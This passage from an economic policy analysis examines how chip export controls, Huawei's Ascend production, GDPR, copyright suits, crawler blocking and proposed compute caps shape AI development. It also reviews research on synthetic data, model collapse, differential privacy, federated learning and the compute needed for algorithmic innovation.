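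CXMT is already starting to make the next generation, HBM3E, because Chinese chip designers are so short of memory. People familiar with its plans say 20–30% of its HBM3E works, compared with about 70% at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. T-Head and Cambricon are testing it and could sell chips that use it in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* (2026).

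Huawei has so far relied heavily on foreign memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates of what Huawei will produce that year.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Ordinary memory with lower bandwidth, probably Chinese |
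| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these 1.5 million chips need foreign memory, and only 16% use Chinese HBM. Huawei also has to share the Chinese HBM with its rivals. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller companies have raised the prices of their AI chips by 20–50%, partly because memory is expensive.

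The memory controls seem to have prompted Huawei to invent the 950PR. A language model first reads the user's whole prompt, which takes a lot of calculation. It then writes the answer token by token, and for each token it has to fetch its parameters and the results it has saved from earlier tokens from memory again. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage, where slower memory does less harm, and saves its HBM for the 950DT.

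HBM is scarce everywhere, so other chipmakers could use the same idea. But Nvidia announced a chip based on it, the Rubin CPX, in September 2025, shortly before Huawei presented the 950PR. Huawei needed the idea more, but Nvidia did not learn it from Huawei.

### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei makes up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72 chips. By September 2026 Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 linked systems of various kinds to more than 370 customers, according to The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. Its next system, due at the end of 2026, will link 8,192 chips.

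All the accelerators in Nvidia's system can exchange data at full speed. Huawei can't do this with 8,192 chips, so it groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Neighbouring chips communicate quickly, but data moving between pods travels over shared links that can become congested. Programmers therefore have to run related calculations on nearby chips.

Epoch AI suggests that mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek's could suit this design. Each chip would hold fewer experts, and most of the messages between them would be tiny. But Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well the full system performs.

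Nvidia has less reason to copy Huawei's approach because it can fit most communication-heavy work into 72 fast chips. It is building larger systems anyway, including a 576-chip version due in 2028.

Using many weak chips also takes more electricity. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same theoretical speed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and needs 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and needed a little over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts for each, a third as much. The Horinger site uses Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, and newer Ascends may narrow the difference.

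### Software and training on Chinese chips

Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, software that they and Nvidia have been improving for almost two decades. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. In September 2026 Huawei counted 5,270 monthly active developers on its AI chips.

DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent its own engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Other developers have had more success:

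- Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascends. Its engineers had to raise the share of the chips' theoretical speed that they could use from 19% to 30%.
- The Chinese lab Z.ai announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascends.
- Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim as one that still needs testing.

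All three reports come from the developers, and Huawei has a commercial interest in promoting its chips. They show that large training runs on Chinese chips are possible, but not that these chips can produce a frontier model. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the company will increasingly train its Qwen models on T-Head's chips. This is because the US limits on renting compute abroad leave it fewer alternatives. Leading Chinese labs still train mostly on Nvidia's chips, some of them apparently rented or smuggled.

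Running a finished model is easier. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to Ascend chips and CANN before launch, and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, half the number Epoch AI estimates Huawei will produce in 2026.

Such customers could help Huawei improve CANN, just as AI companies that pushed Nvidia's chips to their limits showed Nvidia which parts of CUDA were slow. Export controls may speed this up by leaving Chinese labs with fewer other chips to use. But the labs still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them, so some of their most demanding work doesn't run on CANN.

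### Market shares and total output

Chinese companies have gained a lot of market share in AI chips in China. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators there in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and its market share fell to 34%. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, giving it 28% of the market. T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. These figures are from the market researcher IDC, as reported in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, 2026).

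Other estimates also show Chinese companies gaining market share. Everbright Securities, a Chinese broker, put Huawei's share at a fifth in 2025, about double its 2023 share. CSIS cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that domestic companies will supply half the Chinese market in 2026. The Swiss bank UBS expects their share to rise from 40% in 2025 to nearly 90% in 2028.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that the company's share fell to zero, but this conflicts with IDC's count and with the $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter that ended in October 2026. However, IDC did not specify whether its figures include smuggled chips, and it counted units, so a slow H20 counts as much as a chip several times faster.

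China's output is still small by world standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 5.9 million to 23 million, which puts Huawei's computing power at less than 4% of Nvidia's. According to TrendForce, a Council on Foreign Relations study reached the same figure for 2026 and projected a fall to 2% in 2027, even using production forecasts it described as highly optimistic.

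Epoch AI expects that Huawei's output would stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese HBM. CXMT should make far more HBM by then, but Nvidia will get much more computing power from each gigabyte of memory than Huawei does. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could reach 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, and far more than Huawei makes today.

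### The state fund, the controls and Beijing's import blocks

China began its biggest push to build a chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first US rule on AI chips. It has since put about $150 billion of public money into the effort, according to CSIS. The government wanted domestic companies to supply 70% of China's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30%. Chinese customers were reluctant to buy domestic products when foreign ones were better.

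CSIS argues that US controls overcame this reluctance by making customers fear for their foreign supplies. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market, for example, was only 10–15% before the controls tightened, and it rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025. The timing supports this argument, since years of subsidies had done little to change what customers bought. But in 2024 Beijing also reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027, so not all of the shift came from fear of US controls.

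Beijing, rather than Washington, is increasingly the one keeping Nvidia's accelerators out of China. Around September 2025 it reportedly told ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering the H20, and customs officers then began inspecting Nvidia shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *China issues port crackdown on all Nvidia AI chip imports, says report*. Washington approved the much faster H200 in December. Chinese customs blocked it the following month, though Nvidia had expected more than a million orders, according to Report's *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* (2026).

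Some H200s did get through, and several large internet companies each received about 10,000. In November 2026 around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them. Washington had licensed these chips, though it also imposed a 25% tariff and capped sales to China at half the number sold to US customers.

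Nvidia's H200 does calculations about as fast as its H100, so the chips in Hong Kong amount to roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of what Huawei will make in 2026. For now, Beijing's policy protects Huawei from the H200 more than Washington's does, while US controls still keep the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips out of China.

Beijing's policy is partly a response to the US controls. Chinese officials have seen Washington cut off Huawei, the H800 and the H20, so they have good reason to distrust a licence that a president can withdraw. Washington had hoped that H200 sales would slow China's push for chip independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Beijing's response suggests that easing the controls no longer does much to reverse their effect on Chinese policy.

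US controls also hold back the Chinese industry they protect. The ban on selling Nvidia's accelerators gives Huawei customers, but the ban on selling HBM and advanced chipmaking machines keeps it from making enough chips to supply them. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at its September conference that it already can't meet demand. Blocking more Nvidia sales therefore can't increase Ascend production much in the short run. It mostly lets Huawei charge more, and the profits may pay for expansion later.

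State money paid for much of the capacity of China's chip industry, US and Chinese import restrictions gave it customers, and US controls on memory and machines limit how much it can make. Without US controls, China would still have had a chip industry, but a smaller share of it would probably make accelerators. Huawei's Ascends, like its phone chips, would also have been better, because Huawei could have used TSMC's manufacturing and South Korean memory.

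### Sales outside China

Huawei's rotating chairman, Wang Tao, said in September that the company's systems would "offer the world a new option". Huawei is exploring sales in countries including Malaysia and Egypt. But Christophe Batiard, its technology director for Europe, told the Czech site Lupa.cz that it had no current plan to bring AI chips and servers to Europe. He said it would concentrate first on China, a large market it had to serve. As long as Huawei can't fill its orders at home, each chip it sells abroad leaves one fewer for Chinese customers.

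Foreign buyers also have to consider Washington's reaction. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, then softened this to a warning about the risks. The same month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Ascends, but her office quickly withdrew the statement. A company that also wants Nvidia's chips has a strong reason not to buy from Huawei, because the department can refuse to license Nvidia's sales to it.

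China may soon restrict exports too. In October 2026 it proposed licences or bans for 23 AI technologies, including chip designs and computing clusters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Exporters would need a licence for new AI chip architectures and instruction sets, the basic commands a chip can carry out (Colville, *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*).

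The draft is not yet in force, but companies must already register transfers of the listed technologies. The requirement applies when a Chinese company sells the technology abroad, licenses it or comes under foreign control, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Huawei could probably still sell finished chips, but a foreign company would find it harder to license the designs. Research already in the public domain is exempt, so engineers abroad could keep learning from Huawei's published papers.

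### Whether the world has more compute

Chinese chips add to the world's compute unless they displace other chips, which at the moment they mostly don't. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that demand was so strong that the latest US rules would not reduce revenue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If Nvidia can sell elsewhere the chips it can't sell to China, the rest of the world gets those chips and China's own production adds to the total.

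Only some of Huawei's production adds to the global supply of AI chips. Its Ascends with South Korean HBM use memory that other companies would otherwise have put into their own accelerators. That leaves about 990,000 chips with Chinese memory in 2026. Each is roughly half as fast as an H100, so together they amount to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output. The controls added at most this much, because China would have made some of these chips anyway.

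The H200s in Hong Kong are equivalent to roughly 600,000 H100s, and nobody is using them, though Beijing could release them at any time. For now, their delay takes more compute out of use worldwide than a year's output of Ascends with Chinese memory adds.

The balance could change later in the decade if CXMT learns to make HBM reliably, which would add to the supply of a component that limits accelerator production everywhere. Even with output of 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, the benefit would go mainly to Chinese developers, unless Huawei has chips to spare and foreign buyers are willing to risk angering the US government. Nvidia may also have enough capacity by then to serve every customer, in which case an Ascend chip sold in Malaysia would replace an Nvidia chip instead of adding to the total. Buyers could still gain from lower prices.

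## Data, privacy and copyright limits, and training with less or synthetic data

European lawmakers, authors and website owners have all tried to limit what data AI developers may use. Unlike chip controls, most of these limits also apply to the leading American developers. If one of those developers invents a method in response, the method does not have to spread to reach the frontier.

### Privacy law, copyright suits and blocked crawlers

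The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and began to apply it in May 2018. It covers any information about an identifiable person. Firms in the EU, and foreign firms that serve people there, need a legal basis, such as the person's consent, to use this information. Regulators can fine a firm up to 4% of its annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

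GDPR does not ban training on personal data. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that a package of changes to EU digital law confirms that consent is not the only legal basis for large-scale training. GDPR delayed Meta's training on Europeans' public posts but did not prevent it. Meta postponed the plan in June 2024 after the Irish regulator objected, then went ahead in May 2025, letting people opt out instead of asking for their consent.

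Copyright has cost developers more money. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The judge had ruled in June that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. By then Anthropic had lawfully bought and scanned millions of printed books, which took money but no new training method. The settlement was about a ninth of the $13 billion that Anthropic had just raised from investors.

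Website owners can ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, measured how quickly owners did this in 2023 and 2024. Within a year, sites had fully blocked about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training dataset, and 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Among sites that barred any of the AI organisations in the study, 91.5% barred OpenAI and 83.4% barred Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, but many left out Google and Meta.

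*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found a similar pattern in a large collection of captioned images, with sites completely blocking AI crawlers more often than they blocked search engines' crawlers. The images came from Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt, yet about 353,000 of the sites' robots.txt files named its crawler. The owners probably added the rule after Common Crawl had copied their pages. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Established developers still have their older copies, so these blocks probably hurt newcomers more.

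### What GDPR did to ordinary firms

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps launched each quarter fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much, so the missing apps included ones that many people would have installed. The economists used a model of the market to estimate that users would eventually lose 32% of the value they got from apps.

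The study had no comparison group, because GDPR applies to apps from anywhere that process Europeans' data. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had been removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time. Google's store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018, nearly two months before GDPR applied, while Apple's store had no comparable drop. This is a strong objection to the figure for lost apps but a weaker one to the fall in new apps, though the Oxford researchers suggest that stricter reviews by Google contributed to that too.

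Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of GDPR, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. GDPR therefore prevented some innovation, though probably less than the store data imply.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large cloud-computing provider for 2015 to 2021 to compare EU firms with similar American firms that GDPR did not cover. Two years after GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less compute, so they had about 12% less data for each unit of compute. They cut both because data and compute are complements, with an estimated elasticity of substitution ranging from 0.32 in manufacturing to 0.44 in software.

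As with chips, an elasticity this low should turn research towards methods that need less data. It should even raise the reward for that research in units of output, because firms spent only about 0.3 times as much on data as on compute, far below Acemoglu's threshold of 1.27 at the software firms' elasticity.

The incentive was small, however. GDPR raised the cost of data by about 22%, but total production costs by only 0.1–0.6%. The estimates leave out multinational companies and any effects on innovation. Ordinary firms' use of cloud storage is also only a rough guide to how an AI laboratory uses data.

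### Whether GDPR redirected AI research

Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*, sorted AI patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021 by how much data each technology needed. As predicted, they found that after GDPR, applicants with more exposure to the EU market filed more data-saving patents and fewer data-intensive ones. For applicants based in the EU, data-saving patents rose by 1.6 percentage points and data-intensive ones fell by 1.5, according to a blog post on the study, *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?*.

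The two changes nearly cancel out, and total AI patenting in the EU appears to have fallen. Worldwide, AI research shifted in the opposite direction during the 2010s, from data-saving to data-intensive methods. Those data-intensive methods produced today's large language models, so GDPR seems to have steered European inventors away from the research that was advancing the frontier.

Estimates of the effect on the total vary:

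- Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025), in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, found that EU countries produced 10.8% fewer AI patents than they otherwise would have. They dated the effect from 2011, when the EU revived its plans for privacy reform. The boom in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, began the next year and was strongest outside the EU, so it may explain part of the gap. The result also held when they used 2016 or 2018 as the starting date, but this does not remove the problem.
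- Rydfors (2025), in *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, a student thesis, found no significant effect on either the number of AI patents or the share in data-saving fields. It covered only Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands, too few countries to rule out a modest effect.
- Blind, Niebel and Rammer, in *The impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on innovation*, used a survey of German firms in all fields and found that GDPR led to additional innovation. But firms shifted from radical innovations to small improvements, according to ZEW's *How Stricter Data Protection Regulations Impact Innovation in Firms*. A firm that rebuilds its customer database to comply may count as innovating, which fits the weak form of the Porter hypothesis but does little for AI.

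Some inventions are direct responses to GDPR. ITPro's *IBM unveils world-first machine learning training method for GDPR-compliance* describes a way to train a model on less personal data while keeping its predictions accurate. But according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, methods that need little data were already developing quickly for other reasons. A common method is to train a model on a large general dataset and then adapt it with a small specialised one, which helps any developer with little data.

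### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are training examples that a model or program generates. The approach became prominent with Microsoft's phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters, released in June 2023. Microsoft trained it on about 6 billion tokens of selected web data and about 1 billion tokens of textbook passages and exercises written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test. StarCoder, a model from about the same time and about twelve times as large, solved about a third.

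Developers have since refined the process, which typically works like this:

1. They collect starting points, such as web pages, lists of topics or maths problems.
2. They ask a strong model to turn each one into a lesson, a solved exercise or a clearer version of the original, and vary the instructions so that the results differ.
3. They check the results where they can, for example by running code or comparing an answer with a known solution.
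4. They remove duplicates and anything that closely resembles the questions on standard tests.
5. They mix the rest with human-written text and train on it.

Training a model on synthetic data from a stronger model is a form of distillation. A model can also learn from its own output. If it attempts a maths problem ten times and three attempts reach the right answer, developers can train it on those three.

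Frontier developers use synthetic data widely. Sébastien Bubeck, who led Microsoft's work on the Phi models before joining OpenAI, said at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 that OpenAI had used its o3 model to write a curriculum for the new model. Anthropic lists synthetic data among the training sources for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Smaller developers disclose more. More than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens that Arcee used for its Trinity Large model were synthetic.

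Synthetic data do not clearly solve the copyright problem, because the model that generates them has usually been trained on copyrighted text. In the legal article *Training Artificial Intelligence Models on Synthetic Data*, Kristensen, Dunning and Shen call synthetic data "no silver bullet" for the risk of infringement.

### Model collapse and the replies to it

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models deteriorate when each generation trains on the previous one's output, an effect they called model collapse. When they gave the ninth generation of a small language model a passage about medieval architecture to continue, it produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

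Rare things disappear first, because a finite sample often misses them and the next model never sees them. Suppose a program estimates the spread of a bell curve from n examples, draws n new examples from its estimate, and starts again. With the standard estimate, the expected variance after k rounds is

$$\sigma_k^2 = \sigma_0^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^k$$

With 100 examples a round, about 40% of the original variance is gone after 50 rounds.

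Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that developers do not throw away their human-written data. In a simple statistical model, they found that the error keeps growing if each round's synthetic data replace the earlier data, but stays below π²/6 (about 1.64) times its starting level if they are added to the earlier data. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues objected that a bounded error can still be a problem. In their model, if even a small fixed share of the training data is poor synthetic data, adding more data eventually stops helping.

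All three results mostly concern unchecked synthetic data. When a developer tests generated programs and discards those that fail, the tests add information that the generator did not have. This works well for code and maths, but nobody can run a similar test on an essay or a historical claim.

### Training with differential privacy

Language models can memorise passages and repeat them, including private details. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, sets a mathematical limit on how much one example can affect a model. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ by a single example, then for any set S of possible resulting models, the training method M must satisfy

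$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A small ε means that someone who studies the finished model can learn little about whether the example was in the data. The term δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Developers usually meet this condition by changing how the model learns from each batch:

1. They calculate separately how each example would change the model's parameters.
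2. They clip each change to a maximum size, C, so that no example has too much influence.
3. They add up the clipped changes, and add random noise in proportion to C.
4. They update the model with the average.
5. They calculate how much privacy the step has used up, and stop training before the total exceeds the limit they have set.

The amount of noise depends on the largest influence a single example can have, so the noise matters less in a larger batch. Google used batches of about 518,000 passages to train *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with 1 billion parameters. Its ε of 2 means that including or removing one passage could make any outcome at most about 7.4 times more likely, apart from a tiny additional probability. Google tested about a million samples of the training text and found no sign that the model had memorised any of them.

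The table gives percentage scores for VaultGemma, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Factual questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's researchers estimate that models trained with privacy protections perform about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. VaultGemma's older training recipe explains part of its gap to Gemma 3, but the loss from privacy is still large. Its low score on factual questions makes sense, because a model that can learn only a little from any single passage will struggle with facts that appear in only a few passages. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*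 (2026) examines this problem.

The method also uses much more compute. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens over 100,000 training steps, counting repeats, while Google used about 2 trillion for Gemma 3 1B. The privacy guarantee applies to each 1,024-token passage rather than each person, so someone whose details appear in many passages has less protection.

### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a model on data that stay on users' own devices. Google introduced it in 2016 and used it to improve word predictions on its phone keyboard:

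1. A server sends the current model to a group of phones.
2. Each phone trains the model for a while on its own data.
3. The phones send back the changes to the model, but not the data.
4. The server averages the changes, giving more weight to phones with more data, and starts again.

If one phone with 100 examples raises a parameter by 0.4 and another with 300 examples raises it by 0.8, the server raises it by 0.7. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct private data from these parameter changes, so Google later added differential privacy.

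Federated learning suits small models that learn from what people type. A phone can't hold or train a frontier model, so leading developers still gather their data in one place for their main training runs.

### Training only on openly licensed text

A developer can also avoid copyright disputes by using only text that its owners have released for reuse or that copyright no longer covers. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected 8 terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, government documents and old books. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter versions of a model called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

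Comma performed about as well as the first two generations of Meta's Llama at the same size. The 2-trillion-token version scored roughly 50% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 46% for Llama 2 7B. It did much better on HumanEval, a coding test, with about 44% against 26%, but worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, with about 64% against 76%. This is probably because openly licensed collections contain a lot of code and scholarship but fewer of the blogs and casual pages that describe everyday life.

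Llama 2 was almost two years old when Comma came out, and 7-billion-parameter models were far from the frontier. Scaling up would be difficult, because 8 terabytes is only about 2 trillion tokens, less than a sixth of the dataset Google used for VaultGemma. Synthetic text could add to the supply, but Kandpal and colleagues excluded text written by language models because its legal status is unsettled.

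### Whether any law deserves the credit

| Method | First prominent use | Use in frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | June 2023 | Widespread |
| Differential privacy for neural networks | 2016 | None known in the main training run |
| Federated learning | February 2016 | None known in its original form |
| Openly licensed text only | 2024–2025 for large datasets | None known |

Google's researchers published federated learning two months before the EU adopted GDPR and more than two years before it applied, so the method can't have been a response to the costs of complying with it. But the European Commission had proposed GDPR in 2012, so companies may have invested in privacy research partly because they expected stricter rules. The federated learning paper referred to a White House report on consumer privacy from the same year, which favoured collecting only the data a service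 needs. GDPR may well have encouraged the method's later use, as the rise in data-saving patents suggests.

Developers now use synthetic data to train frontier models, but mainly for reasons that copyright and privacy law did not create. Microsoft's researchers presented phi-1 as a test of whether better data could make up for a smaller quantity, not as a way around copyright. High-quality human text is also running short. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the public supply between 2026 and 2032. Models that reason step by step need examples of complete reasoning, which people rarely write down.

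Copyright probably strengthened the case for synthetic data only slightly, because synthetic text would have been cheaper than lawfully bought books even if no author had sued. Suppose a book contains 130,000 tokens and a model can write a million tokens for $5. A $10 second-hand copy then costs about $77 per million tokens. Anthropic's settlement, at $3,000 a book, comes to about $23,000 per million tokens, but that was the price of using pirated copies.

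Of these innovations, copyright limits most plausibly spurred the openly licensed models, whose developers cite lawsuits and authors' lack of consent as reasons for their work. But so far, these models have shown only that developers can match older systems without training on unlicensed text.

Research on privacy may still have unintentionally helped frontier developers. In 2023 Google DeepMind adapted federated learning into DiLoCo, a method for training one model on groups of chips with slow connections between them. Each group trains on its own for a while and then shares its changes, as phones do in federated learning. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train a 10-billion-parameter model on computers on three continents. The leading developers haven't disclosed whether they use it for their largest models, but some now have more chips than a single site can power,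 which gives them a reason to use it.

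## Caps on computing power for every developer

Some proposals would limit computing power for all AI developers, including the leading American ones. Like most limits on data, a worldwide cap would apply to frontier developers, so their inventions would not have to spread to reach the frontier. But those inventions would have to make up for the frontier developers' own loss of computing power. In Alfaro and colleagues' simulation of a worldwide cut in rare-earth supply, new inventions did not make up for the loss.

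Governments could cap the operations a developer runs or the hardware it uses. A cap on operations might give each developer 10²¹ FLOP a month. A cap on hardware would limit the total speed of the chips a developer owns or uses. For example, a limit of 5,000 trillion operations a second would allow five H100s. A milder rule would limit only the size of a single training run and let developers own as many chips as they like.

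Caps might backfire in two ways. Researchers who can't use more compute might put their effort into better algorithms. Chipmakers might also keep improving and selling chips while a cap lasts, so that progress jumps when it ends, a problem known as hardware overhang.

### What past inventions cost in compute

Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. His paper *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many past innovations would have been possible under a cap. He listed 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, all for pre-training, the first stage of training, on general text. For each one, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

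The table gives four examples, with his hardware figures converted to H100s.

| Innovation | What it does | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | The network design behind today's main language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| FlashAttention | Calculates attention with fewer slow memory transfers | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
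| ZeRO | Spreads a model's training data structures across many chips | Negligible | 50 |

Developing ZeRO took hardly any operations because it leaves the mathematics of training unchanged, so its inventors only had to show that it ran on many chips. A quarter of the innovations similarly needed many chips but few operations. A cap on hardware would have stopped some of them, but a cap on operations would not have.

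Barnett found that about half of the 36 would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, and about half under a cap equal to the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-2. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

This conclusion goes further than the numbers support. Losing half of all innovations would slow progress a lot if the lost half mattered as much as the rest, and a simple count gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor adjustment. Papers also leave out failed experiments, and often the later work that shows whether a method succeeds in a large model. But researchers under a cap could have made do with less computing power or run their chips for longer. Barnett acknowledges these limits, and that he did not cover closed models or the later stages of training.

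The compute used to develop these innovations also grew. Among those that used a significant amount, it rose about 2.5-fold a year, far faster than chips became cheaper. If the trend continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would use 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. At that rate, a cap just high enough for a typical innovation in one year would be about 16 times too low three years later. But researchers may have used more compute because they had more, so the trend does not show how much they needed.

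### Gains that appear only at scale

Inventing a method can take far less compute than benefiting from it. The Transformer's inventors trained their models on a single machine with eight chips, yet the design's largest advantages appear in models far bigger than theirs.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call such methods compute-dependent, as opposed to compute-independent methods, which help at any size. They trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and measured each method's compute-equivalent gain. If a model with the new method needs 25,000 training steps to match what the ordinary model achieves in 50,000, the gain is 2. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

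| Method | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings, which encode the position of each token | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, in which heads share keys and values | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

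The first three rows show that developers with little compute can still make progress. The last two methods hurt the smaller model and had roughly no net effect on the larger one, as expected if they help only at scale, but neither model was big enough to show a benefit. The combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by almost half between the two models, so even these methods may depend on scale.

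Sanderson and colleagues based their estimates of gains in large models on earlier papers, which imply a 20- to 50-fold gain for the Transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixture of experts, against about 1.7-fold each for layer normalisation and rotary embeddings. Josephson, one of the co-authors, estimates in the post *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the total gain. But if each doubling of efficiency counts equally, the share is about 86% at the low ends of the paper's estimates.

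In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT (2025) reached a similar figure by a different method. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested important inventions from that period on small models, and these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other inventions, which they took from the literature, added less than another factor of 10.

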